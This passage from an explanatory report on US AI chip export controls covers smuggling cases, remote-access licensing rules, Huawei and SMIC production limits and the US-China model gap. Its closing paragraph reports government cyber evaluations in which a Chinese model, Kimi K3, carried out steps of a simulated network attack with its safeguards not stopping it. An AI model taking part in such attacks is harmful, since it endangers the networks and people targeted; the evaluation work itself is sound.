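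The widely reported US$2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to one intermediary, not of those known to have reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces only US$510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the intermediary's orders went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that servers worth between US$1.25 billion and US$2.5 billion arrived there.

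The full US$2.5 billion would correspond to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly US$17,700 each. At that price, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling would be worth about US$11.7 billion. Amodei had argued that a US$10 billion trade would be hard to hide. He was partly right, since public allegations cover nearly half of the median estimate, but most of the chips had probably arrived before anyone was charged.

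Within a week of Liaw's arrest, American authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about US$170 million. BISI reports that they are accused of falsely certifying that the servers were not for China. Taiwan's Keelung case involved only 74 servers.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Big cases are easier to find, so these two probably account for a smaller share of all diverted computing power. Even so, checking a few very large buyers could prevent the diversion of much more computing power than pursuing traders who sell a few dozen chips a month.

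### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth US$4.6 billion or more. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found servers with the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage or on their way to a site. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Because the chips may not have been diverted, Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero.

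American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Around the start of November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still called the dealings "completely normal" and said the company had counted every chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

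Huang was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said Nvidia's general counsel had stopped the sales because inspectors could not check some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and had never knowingly diverted chips.

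Reuters and NPR both report that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to having an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, from late 2024 to early 2026. The scandal led him to resign briefly. American officials accuse her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang said he didn't believe he had given her sensitive information, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, but a source told NPR that investigators don't view the company as a target (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

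American export controls rely on sellers to check their buyers.

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian company. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

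Chris McGuire, the former White House official, objected that BIS had not attached the foreign direct product rule to the listing. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his view that Megaspeed could therefore still buy foreign-made chips that no other American rule covers. His claim that the listing has "zero effect" is probably too strong, because BIS has a separate worldwide version of that rule for AI chips and had begun four days earlier to require licences for AI chips going to all three countries.

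### Renting instead of importing

Even if every Megaspeed chip had stayed in South-East Asia, Chinese companies might still have been using them. As BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Data centres there could offer computing power to Chinese customers, apparently legally, so for many of those customers diverting chips to China was not worth the risk.

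Since late 2023, BIS has required a licence for AI chips supplied "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. The legal dispute is over whether "for an entity" includes data-centre tenants, since many companies thought it covered only buyers and owners. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says the phrase always covered data centres where such an entity used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

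Data-centre operators can fairly object that BIS did not state this for three years, while they built a business on the understanding that renting was allowed. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also says that Chinese companies could rent computing power under the earlier controls.

Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might also have acquired Blackwell chips without a licence before May 2026. That month, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the subsidiaries needed one.

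### The limit of 12 million TPP

The November 2026 rule addresses renting directly. A data centre's chip suppliers need a licence if it provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The requirement applies only if the supplier knows about the access, but "knows" has a broad meaning. The supplier must ask how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew. The requirement also covers access through a middleman, such as a Singaporean customer that trains a model for a Chinese company.

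The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies needs a licence, even if it bought the chips years ago for other customers. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The Vanguard USA reports that those without a licence face future export restrictions. Such restrictions would matter much less to an operator that needs no more American chips.

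BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the company files a report. So a Chinese shopping site can use foreign data centres to choose which products to show its customers, but it loses the exemption if it also trains a general chatbot on the same chips.

A separate licence requirement covers every AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the chips, quantities and parties to the deal. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia under this exemption, but the 12 million TPP limit still applies to the computing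 it rents to Chinese companies. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

### Two linked sites

Suppose a Japanese cloud company has 1,000 H200s in Osaka and another 1,000 in Malaysia. It rents 400 at each site to a Shanghai developer. That is 40% of each site, which is below the majority share in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule.

The developer gets 400 × 15,832 ≈ 6.3 million TPP at each site, or about 12.7 million in total. BIS adds the two sites together only if they are "linked", meaning that a network connects them so that they work as a single pool.

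| What the developer rents | Are the sites linked? | TPP that counts | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 chips in Osaka only | – | 6.3 million | No |
| 400 chips at each site | No | 6.3 million per site | No |
| 400 chips at each site | Yes | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The same, but 100 of the 800 chips only run an exempt recommender system | Yes | 11.1 million | No |

In the third row, the cloud company must get a licence by 17 February if it was already renting out the chips before the rule. If it orders 200 more H200s for Osaka, the supplier needs a licence for those too, even if a Japanese customer will use them. New chips for the Malaysian site need a licence in every row, because the cloud company isn't American.

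Lawyers' summaries differ on whether to count several Chinese tenants together. Holland & Knight refers to access for "companies", which suggests counting them together, while the National Law Review refers to "a company". If BIS does count them together, a second Chinese tenant with 400 chips in Osaka would put that site alone over the limit. A cautious operator would assume that BIS counts all Chinese tenants together.

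A Chinese developer can still rent smaller amounts of computing from several unrelated operators. This works poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it works well for answering users' questions. The rule will therefore probably restrict the training of large models much more than their use.

### Can a chip show where it is?

Software can estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's response within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network also causes delays.

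Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. Its use was voluntary, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it, Eastland reported. Megaspeed alone imported more chips than the software covers, which is a little over 100,000 according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

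The Chip Security Act, one of the measures due to go into the annual defence bill, would legally require such checks. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Commerce could choose location signals, inspections or statements from the companies. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs of diversion to the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

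Location signals should cost little per chip because the software already exists. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its new requirement for cloud companies makes the industry's objection hard to defend.

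Buyers may also fear that an American company could use the software to shut down their chips. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's software can't do that. It only monitors the chips, and the customer installs and runs it.

A smuggler is unlikely to leave location-checking software running, so the software is more likely to reveal that a chip is missing than that it is in China. Someone then has to check in person. Location checks also don't stop Chinese users from renting chips remotely, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be.

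### Inspections and customs data

Nvidia has said it will make more physical inspections after delivery. An inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chips picked at random from the import records would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Each inspection can therefore be short, and the main cost is sending qualified people to many sites.

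The alleged dummy equipment in the Super Micro case shows why inspectors should check the identity of working chips as well as count servers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, which give a dishonest operator time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the point is sound, and surprise visits would cost little more than announced ones. Surprise visits would be harder to arrange abroad, because American officials need the host government's consent and a private company can inspect only what its contract allows.

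Customs data could help inspectors decide which sites to visit. Malaysia and China already had the records behind the US$3.2 billion gap, so comparing them earlier would have taken little effort. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Electricity use is a useful check because a data centre that uses far too little power for the chips it imported may no longer have them.

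Governments have commercial reasons to be careful with shipment records, which reveal companies' customers and prices. Malaysia and Singapore also earn money from data centres and might not want to drive customers away. BIS has some leverage because its rule includes the threat of import restrictions and Entity List additions in countries that tolerate evasion, but that threat could also make officials there less willing to share what they know.

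### Rewards for informants

Large smuggling schemes need many people, any of whom could report the others. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported that the House still had to vote on the bill.

The fines would pay for the programme, so the government would give up revenue instead of needing a new budget. For a fine as large as Seagate's US$300 million, the reward would be US$30 million to US$90 million. But someone who informs on a shell company with no assets might get nothing, because BIS can't share a fine it never collects.

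Employers may object that large rewards encourage false or exaggerated reports. The bill would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of each credible report, adding to its investigators' workload.

### Does BIS have enough staff?

BIS's workload is growing quickly even without informants. It must now review licences for five more countries, applications from existing data centres before February, and requests from chip designers for approved status. An earlier CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), found that China's smuggling of American technology had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

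More investigators would cost little compared with the trade they police. An extra US$50 million a year, to take an arbitrary figure, would equal 2% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The usual objection, that better enforcement means slower licences for honest exporters, is mainly a reason to hire more licensing officers too.

Some enforcement gaps exist because the government has chosen not to act, and a bigger budget wouldn't close them. BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing in November 2026, even though officials had flagged more than 100 other companies as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Ten days before BIS listed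 Megaspeed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

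## Can China make up the shortfall with its own chips?

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will probably finish about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. It attributes about 80% of China's home-made AI computing power to Huawei, so all Chinese designers together would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Some of the Ascend chips contain foreign memory that China can no longer buy legally. The memory maker CXMT may now matter more than any other Chinese company to how many AI chips China can make. BIS had still not put CXMT on the Entity List in late November 2026.

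### Logic dies

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that makes 7-nanometre-class chips in volume. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's factories, including those for older chips, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

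Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity vary widely. Nikkei Asia put it at 20,000 wafers a month for 7- and 5-nanometre chips in early 2026, according to MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The firm's earlier *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the 2025 figure at nearly 50,000. Older nodes, which some published figures include, can't explain this gap, because Patel and colleagues count only 7 nanometres and below.

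Yield, the share of dies that work, is also uncertain. MForum.ru mentions 30% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, but only as a rumour. Large dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect:

**yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)**

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect rate, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, which would have a yield of 18%. The new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which would have a yield of 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 25 Ascend 950s from each wafer but only seven 910Cs. That is probably why Huawei shrank the dies once it could no longer rely on TSMC.

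At 25 chips per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 5,000 wafers a month, a quarter of even the lowest capacity estimate. But Huawei has to share SMIC's capacity with other companies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

The November rule could reduce China's AI chip output even where it stops only phone chips. By ordering from TSMC, Xiaomi and Oppo left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips, as Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025. If Washington now refuses licences for those orders and they move to SMIC, 10 million phone processors would take about 2,600 wafers a month, roughly half the number needed for the 1.5 million Ascends.

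### Memory

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in December 2024, during the few weeks between BIS's announcement of the memory control and the compliance deadline. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so those 7 million are enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the stockpile and some smuggled memory could supply another 430,000 of the chips in 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

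China's own output of HBM is much less clear. CXMT planned to start producing HBM3, the generation before the H200's memory, in 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the memory was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Patel and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

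Huawei has adapted its chips to the memory shortage. The Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production early in 2026, probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. The 950DT has the same logic dies but faster memory. Huawei calls both kinds of memory its own and hasn't said who makes them. If CXMT isn't producing the faster kind in volume, the 950DT's memory may be smuggled, or Chinese production may be further along than outsiders think.

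A source told Reuters that Chinese companies still buy Korean and American HBM on the grey market, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026). Patel and colleagues describe one method, in which two distributors supplied China with HBM attached to chips that didn't work. Memory costs raised the prices of Chinese AI chips by 20% to 50% in two months. Huawei now lists the 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan (about US$37,000), which is US$10,000 more than the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered.

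### Packaging

Packaging is less of a problem. China has large packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, and can still import many of the tools it needs. But Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of Huawei's packages work, which would waste the scarce memory in one of every five.

Packaging will matter more as Huawei tries to quadruple its chips' performance by 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Ascend chips to use this method before 2030.

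### How many Ascends does Huawei make?

The lowest estimate is the American government's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). The Wall Street Journal's sources expected about 1.5 million in 2026, twice as many as in 2025 (World Journal, *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* shows that Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia even with deliberately generous numbers.

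| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | – | Government assessment, method not published |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 300,000 | Compares logic dies with available memory; 2026 assumes Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | For 2026, adds up the chips that each source of memory can supply |
| World Journal | about 750,000 | 1.5 million | People familiar with Huawei's business |
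| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 | 2 million | Generous assumption |

Kessler may have counted only chips that China could make without TSMC's dies, which would explain much of the gap. Huawei's revenue suggests the higher figures are closer to actual output. It earned US$7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If it sold 200,000 chips, the average price would be US$37,500, nearly three times the price of a 910C at the start of 2026. At 800,000 chips, the average would be about US$9,400, which is plausible because some were cheaper 910Bs.

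The estimates for 2026 differ mostly in which memory they include. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 without HBM and 510,000 with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and that number is close to Patel and colleagues' estimate of 300,000. These two estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI takes CXMT's planned capacity from SemiAnalysis. The Wall Street Journal's figure is based on different evidence, but it is a forecast of shipments.

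### Compared with the H200

The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000, about half the H200's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 |

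Epoch AI's total for 2026 implies a TPP equal to the 910C's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* notes that both versions of the 950 have a lower TPP than the 910C. Congressman Moolenaar had predicted a lower TPP for a chip made only in Chinese factories.

The 950DT performs better in use than its TPP suggests. In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it ran a finished model at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports that Chinese media compared DeepSeek's data with Nvidia's published tests and put the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200. That is possible, because running a model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, but separate tests with different software are weak evidence for such a small difference. Huawei's large 950DT systems for training models were still in testing.

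According to TrendForce, the Council on Foreign Relations expected in late 2025 that no Huawei chip would beat the H200 before the Ascend 960, which was then due at the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the first version of the Ascend 960 up to the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). That would put Huawei about three years behind the H200. But Epoch AI, like Feith, expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by then.

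The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are also H200 equivalents. Its estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Chip and memory | Number | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

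Huawei's entire output for 2026 would equal about 800,000 H200s in memory bandwidth. The United States had approved almost exactly that many H200-class chips for China by May, so full delivery would have matched Huawei's output for the year.

Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to about 575,000 H200s, if a 910B counts as half a 910C. Its output is therefore growing by about 86% in number of chips but only 53% in computing power. Without foreign memory, the 2026 total would fall to about 500,000 H200 equivalents, or to 379,000 if CXMT's HBM is also not ready.

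### Memory or logic?

Memory is probably the scarcest input now. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for. They also report that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines. Huawei also gave half its chips slower memory, which it is unlikely to have done if it had enough HBM.

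DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagrees. World Journal reports that he told investors the main shortage from 2026 to 2028 is in advanced manufacturing capacity. He may be right about the 950PR, whose supply falls short of demand even though it needs no HBM. If Washington allowed HBM sales again, Huawei could quickly turn 950PRs into 950DTs. But to make many more chips, it would need more wafers from SMIC or unused dies in stock.

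The memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei could then make about 1 million H200 equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone. By then, the weak performance of each chip, which depends on the machines SMIC can buy, would be a larger part of the problem.

### What the machines allow

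Lithography machines print a chip's pattern onto the wafer with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 under American pressure. SMIC therefore uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes some layers several times to get finer patterns. The extra exposures take machine time and create more chances for error, which raises costs and lowers yields. Epoch AI expects this method to keep SMIC at roughly 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade.

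The controls put a looser limit on how many wafers China can make. Chinese companies bought more than US$13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and IO+ reports that more than 300 are probably in use. According to Patel and colleagues, some SMIC factories could still buy an ASML machine in 2025 that can make 7-nanometre logic chips. World Journal reports that Chinese chipmakers want to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, up from about 30,000 in 2025.

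They couldn't do that soon with Chinese machines. Chinese manufacturers planned to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). The first buyers, SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong, would have to split that supply.

The installed machines also need spare parts, software updates and maintenance, so a ban on servicing could reduce the output of existing factories, not just slow growth as a ban on new sales does. Washington wants the Netherlands to stop nearly all DUV sales and servicing, and the Match Act would press allies to do so. Nobody knows how long Chinese engineers could keep the machines running without outside help. Critics of the bill think the engineers would take some apart and copy them.

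Japan has more influence over memory. To connect the dies in an HBM stack, manufacturers etch tiny vertical holes through the silicon and fill them with metal. According to Epoch AI, American controls cover Lam Research's etching machines for this step but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could still buy the most advanced equipment for this step from Japanese suppliers. As long as HBM is scarce, Japanese limits on these machines would probably reduce China's AI chip output sooner than tighter Dutch limits on lithography. Patel and colleagues also say that delays like those of 2023 are common, that Japan and the Netherlands never match some American equipment controls, and that neither country restricts re-exports through other countries.

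A smuggled EUV machine could raise the limit on what SMIC can make. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML in 2026 that one might be operating in China, which ASML denied. A single machine would probably add little without ASML's engineers and parts. Analysts quoted by World Journal think China needs at least ten years to catch up with existing EUV technology, and the most pessimistic say 50. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) argues that until then, chipmakers can make only limited progress with older machines.

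### Do the restrictions speed up self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, and started a second fund in 2019. A third fund, started in 2024, put US$2 billion into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues.

The best argument against the restrictions is that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which money couldn't do because their chips were worse. Huawei spent almost nothing on chip-making equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer, spending US$7.3 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. Orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others led Huawei to expect US$12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than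 doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Huawei and SMIC now have more money to improve their products.

Something similar could happen with machines. In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Zhang (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the Match Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in saying this, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but Chinese DUV machines would also find buyers more easily if ASML's were unavailable. The restrictions would delay SMIC by a few years, but once the Chinese machines were good enough, the Netherlands would permanently lose its influence over the company.

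Supporters of the controls can answer that access to foreign technology has helped Chinese companies more than losing it has. Huawei made its most powerful chip with TSMC dies and Korean memory, and that chip's successor is weaker. CXMT caught up partly by hiring engineers from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron and learning from American and Japanese equipment makers. Seven years after the Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale, China still has no EUV machine of its own in production.

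Patel and colleagues estimated that if there had been enough HBM for all of SMIC's advanced logic dies, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or almost 4 million H200 equivalents. That is over four times Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The figure is best treated as an upper limit because other chip designers also need SMIC's wafers. It also assumes that the equipment controls stayed in place.

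Without any controls, Huawei could have ordered from TSMC, and Chinese developers could have bought Nvidia's best chips. China would almost certainly have more computing power, but SMIC would have fewer customers. The restrictions have therefore probably reduced China's total supply of computing power while making the country more self-sufficient. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can slow Chinese efforts but can't stop them.

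Relaxing the controls now would not necessarily weaken China's drive for self-sufficiency. World Journal reports that Chinese officials felt insulted when Lutnick spoke of keeping China dependent by selling it Nvidia's "fourth best" product, and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Industry observers quoted by Ma think the move to Chinese chips will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

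The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H200s in 2030, about 14 to 20 times as many as in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

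## Have the limits slowed Chinese AI?

The limits have very probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Their effect on its best models, which have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, is much less clear. Chip shortages have also slowed some Chinese AI services, but hardly anything is public about their effect on China's army.

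### Who has the computing power?

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. About 72% of their computing power ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average. The American share of computing power was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter feature.

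Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated chip sales by owner rather than location, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. Google owned about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of roughly 20 million and a Chinese total of about 1 million. Epoch AI left out smuggled chips, and adding its median estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8%.

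*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave an older estimate of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. That estimate covered only AI supercomputers and counted them by location, so the difference from the newer figures doesn't show that China's share fell by a third.

These shares exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, included them when it put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Before BIS released its rule on remote access, IFP forecast 8.8 million for 2027, with 2.8 million rented. If China lost all the rented chips and the rest of the forecast held, it would have 6 million, still about 30% more than its 2026 total.

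China might have a small share of computing power even without any limits, because its companies spend less. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* cites a UBS estimate that China's internet leaders had capital spending of about US$57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of their American peers' total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies 60% more than it would without the restrictions, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips. That spending would buy a quarter as much computing power at American prices and about 16% as much at prices 60% higher, so on these figures most of the gap comes from lower spending and a smaller part from higher prices.

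But the limits also reduce spending, since companies can't spend money on chips nobody will sell them. The H200s Chinese companies had ordered around the end of 2025 were worth about US$54 billion, nearly as much as the internet leaders' entire capital spending that year. The 60% figure therefore probably understates the effect of the limits.

### How far behind are the best models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models reached the same scores 4 to 14 months later.

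The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones is also informative. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the same index. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI compared GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by the British government's UK AISI, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

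| Measure | Models compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison, October 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |
| British cybersecurity tests, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and closed models | 4–7 |

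Joint American and British tests in July 2026 give a better idea of what such a gap means in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got to step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In another test, on 41 real software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target program for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. But Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

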